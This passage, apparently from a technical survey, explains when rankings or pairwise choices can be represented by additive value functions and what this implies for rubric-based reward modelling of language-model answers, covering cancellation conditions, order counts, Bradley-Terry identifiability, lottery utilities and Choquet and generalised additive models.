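$$x\succsim y\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i f_i(x_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i f_i(y_i).$$

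In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) call the additive model the most widely used and studied model of preference.

The evaluator must at least be able to rank all the options, possibly with ties, without cycles. Additivity is a strong further assumption, even though the curves can have any shape. We can state what it requires purely in terms of which options the evaluator prefers.

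### Preferential independence

Preferences satisfy preferential independence if the choice between two options never depends on the attributes on which they agree. Every additive rule has this property, because an attribute on which two options agree adds the same number to both totals and so cannot affect which total is larger.

Suppose an evaluator likes detail in a correct answer but dislikes it in a wrong one, because it makes the error more convincing. They prefer (correct, detailed) to (correct, brief), and (wrong, brief) to (wrong, detailed). If $g$ is the curve for detail, the first preference requires $g(\text{detailed})>g(\text{brief})$ and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of curves can represent both preferences.

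These preferences are not irrational, and they might even be additive over a different list of attributes. If we described answers by how much correct and how much false information they contain, correct information could always count in an answer's favour and false information always against it. Additivity therefore depends on both the preferences and how we describe the options.

With three or more attributes, preferential independence can fail even if a higher score on each attribute is always better. In *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) imagine a school that values science most and marks students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and language. If two students both have 40 in mathematics, the school prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in language to one with 60 in physics and 90 in language. If both have 80 in mathematics,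 it prefers the one with the higher language mark, because both are already good at a science. The school's preference between the same two combinations of physics and language marks therefore depends on the mathematics mark the students share.

This school does satisfy a weaker condition, which Grabisch and Labreuche call weak independence. When two options differ on a single attribute, the preference between them must not depend on the values they share on the others. They think this generally holds in practice, though a diner who wants white wine with fish and red with meat violates it. An additive rule needs the much stronger condition that the same holds for options that differ on any group of attributes.

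### Double cancellation

When there are only two attributes and more of each is always better, preferential independence holds automatically. For example, if two answers are equally accurate, the clearer one is always preferred. But no sum can represent some preferences of this kind, because they violate a condition called double cancellation.

Let $a,b,c$ be any levels of the first attribute and $p,q,r$ any levels of the second. Double cancellation requires that

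$$\text{if}\quad (a,q)\succsim(b,p)\quad\text{and}\quad(b,r)\succsim(c,q),\quad\text{then}\quad(a,r)\succsim(c,p).$$

Every additive rule obeys it. If $f$ and $g$ are the two curves, the two premises are

$$f(a)+g(q)\ge f(b)+g(p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(b)+g(r)\ge f(c)+g(q),$$

and adding them, then cancelling $f(b)$ and $g(q)$ from both sides, leaves $f(a)+g(r)\ge f(c)+g(p)$.

For a violation, suppose an evaluator marks answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy and clarity, and ranks the nine possible answers in this order, from worst to best (accuracy first, so 21 means accuracy 2 and clarity 1):

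11, 21, 12, 13, 31, 22, 32, 23, 33.

No sum over attributes can represent this evaluator's preferences, even though raising either mark always improves an answer. With marks written as (accuracy, clarity), the evaluator prefers (1,2) to (2,1), so if values add, going from 1 to 2 is worth more on clarity than on accuracy. The evaluator also prefers (2,3) to (3,2), so going from 2 to 3 is worth more on clarity too. Going from 1 to 3 must then be worth more on clarity, which means (1,3) should beat (3,1), but the evaluator prefers (3,1).

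In *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) studied which rankings of a table's cells can arise when each cell is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. They report that, for a table with three rows and three columns, 36 of the 42 strict orders that rise along every row and column can arise this way.

We can find the other six by hand. The three comparisons that caused the trouble above, together with the requirement that more is better, force the order

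11, 21, 12, 13, 31, 32, 23, 33,

with only (2,2) missing. It must come after (1,2) and before (3,2), which leaves three places for it. Swapping the two attributes gives three more orders, so six orders violate double cancellation, and on this grid they are the only ones that no sum fits.

When there are two attributes and more of each is better, a strict preference order can fail to fit any sum only if both attributes have at least three levels. Mallows and Vanderbei prove that if either attribute has only two levels, every such order fits some sum.

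### When the conditions are sufficient

If a sum over attributes represents an evaluator's preferences, those preferences must meet the conditions above. To prove the converse, that preferences meeting the conditions can be represented by a sum, the classic theorems also assume that the attributes vary finely enough for an evaluator to balance a change in one against a change in another.

Debreu proved one of these theorems in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959 discussion paper, published 1960). Suppose at least three attributes matter, each attribute can take any value in an interval, and the evaluator's ranking is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to either option never overturns a strict preference. Then preferential independence guarantees that a sum of continuous curves can represent the ranking.

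If only two attributes matter, the theorem also needs double cancellation or a similar condition. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), which uses Debreu's theorem to study people who care about one another's interests, adds double cancellation to cover someone who cares about their own interests and those of just one other person.

With two attributes, we can plot one on each axis of a graph and draw indifference curves, each joining options that the evaluator likes equally. If $f(x)+g(y)$ represents the preferences, plotting $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ instead of $x$ and $y$ turns every indifference curve into a straight line with the same slope. Debreu based the theorem on a result about when three families of curves can become three families of parallel lines. Here the families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves. Gerhard Thomsen had proved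 that result earlier for smooth curves.

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey reached a similar conclusion by algebra, without assuming continuity. Their theory, conjoint measurement, gives numerical scales to two attributes using only a ranking of their combinations. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, mention a physical example: pairs of mass and velocity, ordered by momentum. Luce and Tukey's theorem for two attributes has four assumptions:

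- The evaluator can rank all combinations consistently, with ties allowed.
- The ranking satisfies double cancellation.
- Solvability: for any option and any new level of one attribute, some level of the other attribute makes the new option exactly as good as the old one.
- The Archimedean condition: if we move along an attribute in steps of equal value, we pass any given level after finitely many steps.

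Preferential independence follows from these assumptions. Suppose $(a,p)\succsim(b,p)$. Solvability gives a level $c$ with $(c,q)\sim(b,p)$, where $\sim$ means equally good. Then $(a,p)\succsim(c,q)$ and $(c,q)\succsim(b,p)$, so double cancellation gives $(a,q)\succsim(b,q)$.

Solvability requires that questions like this one, which Auriau and colleagues put to a car buyer, always have an answer: if an electric car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, at what price would one with a range of 400 km be exactly as attractive? A lexicographic evaluator violates solvability because, for someone who puts accuracy strictly first, no gain in clarity exactly compensates for lower accuracy. Such an evaluator also violates Debreu's continuity assumption.

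Questions of this kind also let us construct the curves. We take the step from accuracy 1 to accuracy 2 as the unit and start at some clarity level $p_0$. We then find the clarity level $p_1$ that makes $(1,p_1)$ exactly as good as $(2,p_0)$, the level $p_2$ that makes $(1,p_2)$ exactly as good as $(2,p_1)$, and so on. Each step in clarity compensates for the same step in accuracy, so all the clarity steps have equal value, and we can set $g(p_0)=0$, $g(p_1)=1$, $g(p_2)=2$. A smaller unit gives a finer scale. Luce and Tukey call the levels $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ a standard sequence. The Archimedean condition ensures that the sequence can't continue forever below some fixed level of clarity.

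Although the evaluator has only ranked options, the curves are unique except for the choice of a zero point on each and a common unit. If one improvement in clarity is worth twice another on one set of curves, the same is true on every set that fits the rankings. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalises Debreu's theorem but argues that the algebraic approach is preferable.

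### Finite data need more conditions

Solvability describes most preference data poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, there may be no clarity score that exactly makes up for a lost point of accuracy, and yes-or-no criteria rarely allow an exact trade-off. Without solvability, a preference order can satisfy both preferential independence and double cancellation even though no sum represents it.

Mallows and Vanderbei found examples when one attribute has three levels and the other has four. Suppose that accuracy goes from 1 to 3 and clarity from 1 to 4, and that an evaluator makes four choices:

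- (2,1) over (1,2), so the accuracy step 1–2 is worth more than the clarity step 1–2.
- (1,4) over (2,3), so the accuracy step 1–2 is worth less than the clarity step 3–4.
- (2,2) over (3,1), so the accuracy step 2–3 is worth less than the clarity step 1–2.
- (3,3) over (2,4), so the accuracy step 2–3 is worth more than the clarity step 3–4.

The clarity step 3–4 is the larger of the two clarity steps when measured against the lower accuracy step, but the smaller when measured against the higher one. Triple cancellation excludes this by requiring that which of two steps is larger not depend on what we measure them against. In the notation of *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015), the condition is that if $ap\precsim bq$, $ar\succsim bs$ and $cp\succsim dq$, then $cr\succsim ds$.

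A sum fits 295 of the 462 rising orders on this grid. Another 159 violate double cancellation, and the remaining 8 satisfy it but violate triple cancellation. Mallows and Vanderbei hoped these two conditions would be enough to guarantee a sum on larger grids too. They were enough on the three-by-five and four-by-four grids, but on the three-by-six grid, 40 of the 87,516 orders satisfied both conditions and still fitted no sum.

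All these conditions follow one pattern, which *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* (Araujo, Black and colleagues, 2023) states in general form. If two lists of options are equally long and every level of every attribute appears as often in one as in the other, any additive rule gives them the same total value. An evaluator with additive preferences therefore can't prefer each option in one list to the option in the same position in the other. Double cancellation uses lists of three options and triple cancellation uses lists of four.

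If the evaluator has strictly ranked a finite set of options, these conditions together are also sufficient, provided an option may appear more than once in a list. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Each comparison is an inequality between sums of unknown numbers, and if no numbers satisfy all the inequalities, some combination of the inequalities adds up to a contradiction. Dana Scott used this approach in 1964 to settle when finite rankings are additive. *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability* (Narens, 1974) describes the approach as basically a matter of solving finite sets of inequalities.

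A computer can do this directly. Mallows and Vanderbei gave each level an unknown value between 0 and 1, required each option's total to exceed the total of the option ranked below it by at least $\varepsilon$, and used linear programming to make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the values found with it define curves that fit; otherwise, no curves fit.

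The first example of an order that satisfies preferential independence but fits no sum came from probability theory. According to Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Bruno de Finetti asked in 1951 whether every reasonable ranking of events by likelihood comes from probabilities. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, so this is mathematically the same as asking whether a ranking of answers comes from adding up weights for the criteria each one meets. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some reasonable rankings do not come from probabilities, and that the smallest counterexamples have five outcomes.

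Maclagan gives such an example, which we can read as a rubric with five yes-or-no criteria. Let $w_i$ be the value of meeting criterion $i$. The order includes four comparisons that require

$$\begin{aligned}
w_1+w_2&>w_4, & w_1+w_4&>w_2+w_3,\\
w_2+w_4&>w_1+w_5, & w_3+w_5&>w_1+w_2+w_4.
\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand sides sum to $2w_1+2w_2+w_3+2w_4+w_5$, and so do the right-hand sides, which is impossible. Yet the ranking of all 32 combinations of criteria satisfies preferential independence and is very close to additive. Reversing the comparison between criterion 4 and criteria 1 and 2 together, wherever it occurs in the ranking, gives an order that the weights 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 reproduce completely.

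No finite list of conditions is enough to guarantee that a sum can represent the preferences for every number of attributes. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) shows that the logic of comparative probability, which deals with such rankings of events, has no finite set of axioms.

### How many orderings does an additive rule allow?

One measure of how much an additive rule restricts preferences is the share of possible preference orders that a sum can produce. For yes-or-no attributes, we can calculate this share by counting only strict orders in which gaining an attribute always makes an option better.

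Three attributes A, B and C give eight options, from none of them to all three. The option with none always ranks lowest and the one with all three always ranks highest, so only the three single attributes and the three pairs need ordering. Suppose that, on their own, A ranks below B and B ranks below C. Then AB must rank above B, and AC and BC must both rank above C. If AB ranks below C, only the order of AC and BC is left open, which gives 2 orders. If AB ranks above C, all three pairs rank above C and can be in any order, which gives 6. That makes 8 orders for each of the 6 ways to rank the single attributes, or 48 in total.

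If the rule must be a sum with weights $a<b<c$, the pairs must come in the order AB, AC, BC, because $a+b<a+c<b+c$. Only the comparison between AB and C is still open. C beats AB with weights 1, 2 and 4, but AB beats C with weights 2, 3 and 4. Each of the 6 rankings therefore allows 2 orders, so an additive rule can produce 12 of the 48.

The other 36 violate preferential independence. For example, if B beats A but AC beats BC, adding C reverses the evaluator's preference between A and B.

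The share falls very quickly as attributes are added. *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (Brouwer and Christensen, 2017) calculates the total number of rising orders. Maclagan counted the independent ones and the additive ones, but treated orders that differ only in the attributes' labels as the same, so the table multiplies Maclagan's figures by the number of ways to label the attributes.

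| Yes/no attributes | All rising orders | Satisfy preferential independence | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,680,384 | 336 | 336 |
| 5 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 65,520 | 61,920 |
| 6 | about 1.4 × 10⁵³ | 121,999,680 | 89,414,640 |

With four attributes, an additive rule can produce about one order in 5,000. With five, it can produce about one in 240 trillion.

Almost all of this restriction comes from preferential independence. With up to four attributes, every independent order can be represented by a sum. With five attributes, 5% of the independent orders cannot, and with six, 27% cannot. *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) notes that independent orders are also called "completely separable preference orders".

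These counts weight every order equally, but evaluators' preferences are not random draws from the list. Most of the 1,680,384 orders of four attributes are probably too erratic to describe anyone. The counts measure how much a designer assumes by adding up a rubric's criteria. Finding out how often that assumption is wrong would require data on actual evaluators.

### A weighted sum allows far fewer

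An additive rule is equivalent to a weighted sum when attributes are yes-or-no, but the two differ greatly when attributes have graded marks, because only the weighted sum must give every one-mark step on an attribute the same value.

Suppose an evaluator values a rise in accuracy from 1 to 2 much more than a rise from 2 to 3. With answers written as (accuracy, clarity), this evaluator prefers (2,1) to (1,2) and (2,2) to (3,1). A weighted sum can't fit both choices, since the first requires more weight on accuracy than on clarity and the second requires less. An additive rule can fit both, for example if levels 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 0, 2 and 4 for clarity. Then (2,1) beats (1,2) by 3 to 2, and (2,2) beats (3,1) by 5 to 4.

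We can count the strict orders a weighted sum allows. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of $t$, an answer's value is its accuracy plus $t$ times its clarity. As $t$ changes, the order changes only when two answers tie, which happens when $t$ equals a difference in accuracy divided by a difference in clarity. With marks from 1 to 3, the differences are 1 or 2, so ties occur only at $t=\tfrac12$, $1$ and $2$. These values separate four ranges of $t$, each with its own order. The same argument gives the last column of the table below, and Mallows and Vanderbei's results give the rest.

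| Levels of the two attributes | Rising orders | Satisfy double cancellation | Additive | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 42 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 462 | 303 | 295 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 24,024 | 7,592 | 6,660 | 8 |

On the smallest grid, free curves can produce 86% of the rising orders and a weighted sum fewer than 10%. With marks from 1 to 5 on both attributes, a weighted sum can produce 12 of the about 700 million rising orders.

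Additive rules also represent a smaller share of the orders as the scales get longer, falling from 86% with three levels per attribute to 28% with four. Araujo and colleagues prove that this share tends to zero as the grid grows, provided both attributes have at least three levels. But on these small grids, a designer gives up much more by requiring each attribute to contribute linearly than by requiring the contributions to add. Designers who score answers on graded scales and then fit only weights, as in most of the methods described earlier, therefore assume much more than additivity.

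### Sure options and lotteries

The conditions so far concern choices between options that the evaluator is certain to get. Decision theorists also study choices between lotteries, which give each option with some probability. "Additive" has a stricter meaning for lotteries, and the standard reference is a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

For lotteries, a person's utility function gives each option a number so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first appeared in 1995) calls attributes additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute's levels the same probabilities, however those levels are combined. This holds exactly when the utility function itself is a sum of one function per attribute.

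In their example, a person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼. Another gives a probability of ½ to being both and ½ to being neither. Health and wealth each have a probability of ½ in both lotteries. But the first lottery has an expected utility of 2 and the second has 2.5, so the person prefers the second, and the two attributes are not additively independent.

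Without lotteries, the same person's preferences are additive. If health has a value of 2 and wealth a value of 1, the sums 3, 2, 1 and 0 rank the four outcomes correctly.

The difference arises because we can transform the utilities more freely when we rank only sure outcomes than when we also rank lotteries. Adding 1 to each utility gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, which we can write as products with a factor of 3 for health and a factor of 2 for wealth. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums and keeps the order of sure outcomes, but it would change the ranking of lotteries, because the average of several logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

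Utility independence is an intermediate condition under which preferences between lotteries over some attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. If it holds for every group of attributes, the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative, as Ha and Haddawy (2013) explain in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, following Keeney and Raiffa. The health and wealth example satisfies this condition, and its utility function is multiplicative.

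Ha and Haddawy also show how assuming a sum can give the wrong ranking when utility is really a product. Suppose two attributes run from 0 to 1 and utility is their product. The first plan gives (1,0) or (0,1), each with probability ½. The second gives each of these outcomes with probability ¼ and (⅓,⅓) with probability ½. The first plan has the higher average on both attributes, ½ against 5/12, so every sum with positive weights ranks it higher. But the second plan has the higher expected utility, 1/18 against 0.

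The same problem arises for a language model, because it usually samples its answers from a distribution, and reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over that distribution. If evaluators value answers by accuracy times clarity, a reward of log accuracy plus log clarity ranks single answers exactly as they do, but it can favour a different policy. We cannot tell from rankings of single answers which of the two rewards to average. Bradley-Terry scores contain more information than a ranking, since they depend on how often evaluators choose each answer. But those frequencies show how consistently people prefer one answer to another, not what risks they would take to get it.

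## Which composition rules can comparisons tell apart?

Even if one evaluator compares every possible pair of answers as many times as we like, we might not learn that evaluator's composition rule, because different rules can lead to the same choices. How many rules remain possible depends on whether we use only which answer wins or also how often it wins.

### What a complete ranking leaves open

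If the evaluator makes no mistakes and has no circular preferences, unlimited comparisons give a complete ranking of the answers, including ties. A ranking cannot distinguish a rule from an increasing transformation of it. For example, squaring a positive sum changes the values but not the order. A ranking also cannot distinguish a product of positive scores from a sum that allows any curve to be applied to each score before adding, because taking the logarithm of the product gives such a sum and preserves the order.

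Weighted sums can also reproduce rules that don't seem to involve adding. For example, a lexicographic evaluator might mark each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and tone, then compare answers on accuracy first, using clarity to break ties and tone to break any that remain. Weights of 25, 5 and 1 reproduce this evaluator's ranking of all 125 possible combinations of marks. One extra point of accuracy adds 25 to the sum, while the largest possible gain from clarity and tone together is 20 + 4 = 24. Similarly, one extra point of clarity adds 5, while the largest possible gain from tone is 4.

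Someone who refuses on principle to trade accuracy for clarity therefore makes the same choices as someone who would trade it only for a larger gain in clarity than a five-point scale allows. A finer scale could distinguish them. If accuracy were marked in steps of a hundredth, the lexicographic evaluator would choose (4.01,1,1) over (4,5,5), but the second answer would have the higher weighted sum, 130 to 106.25. Larger weights would make the two rules agree again, though no finite weights are large enough if accuracy can vary continuously.

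Even if a weighted sum is the correct rule, a ranking determines the weights only roughly. With two attributes on a five-point scale, any weight on accuracy above 80% makes one point of accuracy worth more than four points of clarity, so an evaluator who gives accuracy 81% of the weight ranks every pair the same way as one who gives it 99%.

With curves in place of weights, a sum can also imitate the minimum. Suppose that marks of 1, 2 and 3 are worth −100, −10 and −1 on both accuracy and clarity. The possible totals are:

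| Marks, in either order | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −200 |
| 1 and 2 | −110 |
| 1 and 3 | −101 |
| 2 and 2 | −20 |
| 2 and 3 | −11 |
| 3 and 3 | −2 |

An evaluator who ranks outputs by their lower mark and breaks ties by the higher one would give this ranking. No weighted sum of the raw marks can produce it, but a sum can if each mark is first transformed by a freely chosen curve.

The plain minimum, which leaves those ties unbroken, treats (1,1) and (1,3) as equally good but prefers (3,3) to (3,1). Clarity therefore matters when accuracy is 3 but not when it is 1. This violates preferential independence, so no sum fits. But the only evidence against a sum is exact ties, and that evidence disappears if the interface forces a choice and the evaluator breaks ties in favour of the higher mark.

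### What choice frequencies add

Real evaluators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency is informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if answer A beats answer B with probability $P$, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=r(A)-r(B).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. With enough repeated comparisons, we could measure it for every pair and so learn the gap between any two scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses this to explain why such choices determine each option's total reward up to an additive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that, paradoxically, comparisons with this kind of noise reveal more than noiseless ones, which give only the order of the options.

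One rule scores an answer by adding its accuracy and clarity, and another squares that sum and divides it by 5. The two rules always rank answers the same way, and we divide by 5 so that they also make the same prediction about the first comparison.

| Comparison | Sum | Square of the sum, divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) against (1,1) | Gap of 1; (2,1) wins 73% of the time | Gap of 1; (2,1) wins 73% of the time |
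| (5,5) against (5,4) | Gap of 1; (5,5) wins 73% of the time | Gap of 3.8; (5,5) wins 98% of the time |

Whether the difference matters depends on how developers use the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that optimising answers only requires learning the reward up to an increasing transformation. This is true if the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but not if they use the standard training objective, which penalises drifting from the original model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the original model's odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the odds of (5,5) against (5,4) are multiplied by 2.7 under the sum and by 45 under the squared sum.

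### When the noise model is wrong

The analyst needs the right link function to infer gaps in value from choice frequencies. Suppose an evaluator's choices follow the normal curve and three answers are spaced one unit apart in value. Each answer beats the next one down 84% of the time, and the best beats the worst 97.7% of the time. An analyst who assumes the logistic curve converts these frequencies into gaps of 1.67 and 3.76, so the larger gap appears to be 2.25 times the smaller when it is actually twice as large. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. Kallus instead leaves the link unrestricted and learns a policy without first estimating a reward.

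*Sign-SZPO* (2025) goes further and considers it difficult, if not impossible, to recover the true reward when the link is unknown. Its training method uses only which option is better, not by how much. The claim seems too pessimistic if the same unknown link applies to every comparison, because options that win equally often then have equal reward gaps, whatever the link's shape. The sum predicts that (2,1) beats (1,1) exactly as often as (5,5) beats (5,4), while the squared sum predicts different rates, so we could tell the two rules apart without knowing the link.

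We lose this evidence if the amount of noise varies along the scale. Suppose the evaluator goes by the sum, which is $u$ for one answer and $v$ for the other, but chooses more consistently between good answers than between bad ones. If we model this by dividing the gap by a noise level of $5/(u+v)$, the log-odds become

$$\frac{u-v}{5/(u+v)}=\frac{u^2-v^2}{5}.$$

An evaluator who squares the sum and has constant noise cares more about improvements at the top of the scale. An evaluator who uses the sum itself, but notices improvements at the top more reliably, can produce exactly the same frequencies for every pair, so no number of comparisons can tell the two apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* similarly notes that comparisons reveal the spacing of rewards under Bradley-Terry noise, but not under many other kinds of noise.

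A related problem in psychology is that of removable interactions, which disappear under some increasing transformation of the overall value. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reviews the field 33 years after Geoff Loftus explained that interactions are removable if they don't cross over, meaning that no effect changes direction. Such interactions depend on the measurement scale, so psychologists cannot draw unambiguous conclusions from them about mental processes.

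Win rates easily produce an apparent interaction of this kind. Suppose accuracy and clarity are yes-or-no attributes, and an evaluator compares each answer with the same reference answer. An answer with neither attribute wins 50% of the time, one with either attribute alone wins 88%, and one with both wins 98%. Clarity then adds 38 percentage points to the win rate of an inaccurate answer but only 10 to that of an accurate one. On the log-odds scale, the three win rates are 0, 2 and 4, so clarity adds 2 in both cases and there is no interaction. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about experiments in which people judge whether statements are true.

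If an effect changes direction, no increasing transformation can remove the interaction. For example, an evaluator who likes detail in correct answers and dislikes it in wrong ones has an interaction on every scale. Loftus's rule is reliable only for small designs. If both attributes have three levels, the six rising orders that violate double cancellation contain no reversals, but no transformation turns them into sums.

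### A lexicographic evaluator who makes mistakes

The weights 25, 5 and 1 reproduce a lexicographic ranking, but they predict very strange choice frequencies. Suppose that when two answers differ only by one point of tone, the better one wins 75% of the time. Its odds are 3 to 1, so its log-odds are about 1.1. Under these weights, the log-odds are about 5.5 for one point of clarity and about 27 for one point of accuracy. If two answers differed only by one point of accuracy, the evaluator would choose the less accurate one about once in 850 billion comparisons.

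Choosing other scores hardly helps. In the lexicographic ranking, twenty one-point steps in tone lie between (1,1,1) and (2,1,1), four at each of the five levels of clarity. Gaps between Bradley-Terry scores add up, so if every step in tone has log-odds of 1.1, the log-odds of preferring (2,1,1) to (1,1,1) must exceed 22. Comparisons of these two outputs would then favor (1,1,1) less than once in 3 billion.

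People who check accuracy first can easily misjudge it. Suppose accuracy and clarity are yes-or-no. An evaluator tries to pick the accurate answer when only one is accurate, and the clear one otherwise, but picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If all six possible pairs are equally common and an analyst fits a weighted sum with the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting weights are about 1.14 for accuracy and 0.59 for clarity.

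| Comparison | Evaluator picks the first | Fitted sum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear against neither | 75% | 85% |
| Accurate only against clear only | 75% | 63% |
| Answers that differ only in accuracy, better one first | 75% | 76% |
| Answers that differ only in clarity, better one first | 75% | 64% |

The analyst would report that accuracy matters about twice as much as clarity and that clarity partly makes up for inaccuracy, but for this evaluator it never does. Checking how often the model picks the right winner would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted sum favours the answer the evaluator prefers in every pair. The mistake is visible only in how often each answer is chosen. A lexicographic evaluator chooses the more accurate answer no more often when it is also the clearer one, but any sum that rewards clarity predicts that it would.

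### Rules with interactions, and what they cost

Analysts who suspect an interaction can fit a more general rule, at the cost of more parameters. One option is multilinear utility, which gives each attribute its own curve and then adds the curves and their products. For two attributes it is

$$r=k_1f_1(x_1)+k_2f_2(x_2)+k_{12}f_1(x_1)f_2(x_2).$$

The earlier utilities for health and wealth (5 for both, 2 for health alone and 1 for wealth alone) fit this form as $2h+w+2hw$, where $h$ and $w$ are 1 or 0. Bacchus and Grove note that utility must be multilinear if preferences between lotteries over any single attribute don't depend on the levels of the others. The number of constants can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, because every group of attributes can have its own product with its own constant.

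Generalised additive independence, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967, takes a different approach. The rule is still a sum, but each term may depend on several attributes, and an attribute may appear in several terms:

$$r(x)=\sum_{S}u_S(x_S),$$

where $x_S$ contains the levels of the attributes in group $S$. A term for accuracy and detail together, plus a term for clarity, would represent the evaluator who dislikes detail in wrong answers. In the lottery version of the theory, this form is correct exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within every group.

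When the terms of a utility model share attributes, comparisons can determine the total but not the separate terms. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, explain why using three attributes and the utility $u_1(x_1,x_2)+u_2(x_2,x_3)$. We can add any function of $x_2$ to the first term and subtract it from the second without changing any total. Suppose the first term is 10 at one level of $x_2$ and 5 at another. If we subtract 5 at the first level and add 5 at the second, the values become 5 and 10. With the opposite changes to the second term, the evaluator's choices stay the same, even though the first term now favours the other level. One term therefore can't be read as a preference in its own right, because its values depend on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the total between the terms.

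Grabisch and Labreuche partly solve this problem for models whose terms involve at most two attributes. They prove that if a higher mark never lowers the total, we can always choose terms that never fall as marks rise. This also makes the model much easier to fit. With ten attributes on five-point scales, the theorem reduces the number of conditions needed to ensure that a higher mark never lowers the total from 78,125,000 to 1,840.

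The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives a weight to every group of attributes instead of just to single ones. For accuracy $a$ and clarity $c$, it is

$$\min(a,c)+v_a\max(0,a-c)+v_c\max(0,c-a).$$

An answer's value is its lower mark plus a fraction of the gap between its two marks. That fraction is $v_a$ or $v_c$, depending on which mark is higher. If $v_a$ and $v_c$ add up to 1, the formula is a weighted sum. If both are 0 it is the minimum, and if both are 1 it is the maximum. With both at 0.3, (5,2) is worth 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9, so it ranks below (3,3), which is worth 3.

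With three or more attributes, the Choquet integral can represent preferences that violate preferential independence, such as those of the school that favours physics over language for students who are weak in mathematics and language over physics for students who are strong in it. Suppose mathematics and physics each have a weight of 0.45 alone, language alone has 0.3, the two sciences together have only 0.5, and either science with language has 0.9. When two students both have 40 in mathematics, the one with the higher physics mark scores higher overall, 71.5 to 67. When both have 80, the one with the higher language mark scores higher, 81 to 74.5.

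The drawback, as Grabisch and Labreuche point out, is that the attributes need a common scale. The formula compares accuracy directly with clarity, so a 4 must mean the same level of quality on both. A weighted sum doesn't need this assumption, because adjusting an attribute's weight can offset a change in its units.

A Choquet integral can also produce the same ranking as an additive rule. If the integral gives each of two attributes a weight of 0.3 and marks run from 1 to 5, an additive rule that values the marks at 0, 42, 72, 82 and 87 on each attribute ranks all 25 answers the same way. An analyst with a complete ranking could therefore describe the evaluator either as giving partial credit for uneven answers or as valuing each further point less than the last.

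The next table shows the number of free values in each rule when every attribute has five levels. The numbers exclude the overall constant, which comparisons cannot determine, and any values that could shift between terms without changing the total.

| Rule | 4 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4 | 10 |
| Additive rule with free curves | 16 | 40 |
| Choquet integral of the raw marks | 15 | 1,023 |
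| Multilinear utility | 27 | 1,053 |
| Generalised additive, all pairs of attributes | 112 | 760 |
| Separate value for every combination | 624 | 9,765,624 |

### How far off can a wrong rule be?

Kitch and Shah ask how badly each family can fail when an evaluator's true rule is outside it but still never penalises a higher mark. They use overall ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. Ratings contain more information than comparisons, but the main proofs depend on the order of the ratings, so they also apply to rankings.

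Their first result concerns a large family: multilinear rules, with every possible product of attributes, followed by any increasing transformation. This includes weighted sums and all additive rules. They construct a rule outside the family by giving answers these ratings, in twelfths:

| Accuracy | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 | Clarity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
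| 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

In a multilinear rule, the gain from a step in accuracy equals the size of the step times a multiplier that depends only on clarity. Let $p_1,p_2,p_3$ be the three accuracy steps and $s_1,s_2,s_3$ the multipliers at the first three clarity levels. With accuracy first, the answers (1,2), (2,1), (3,1) and (2,2) have ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first accuracy step at clarity 2 covers this whole range, and the second step at clarity 1 covers only the middle of it, so $s_2p_1>s_1p_2$. Three similar comparisons give

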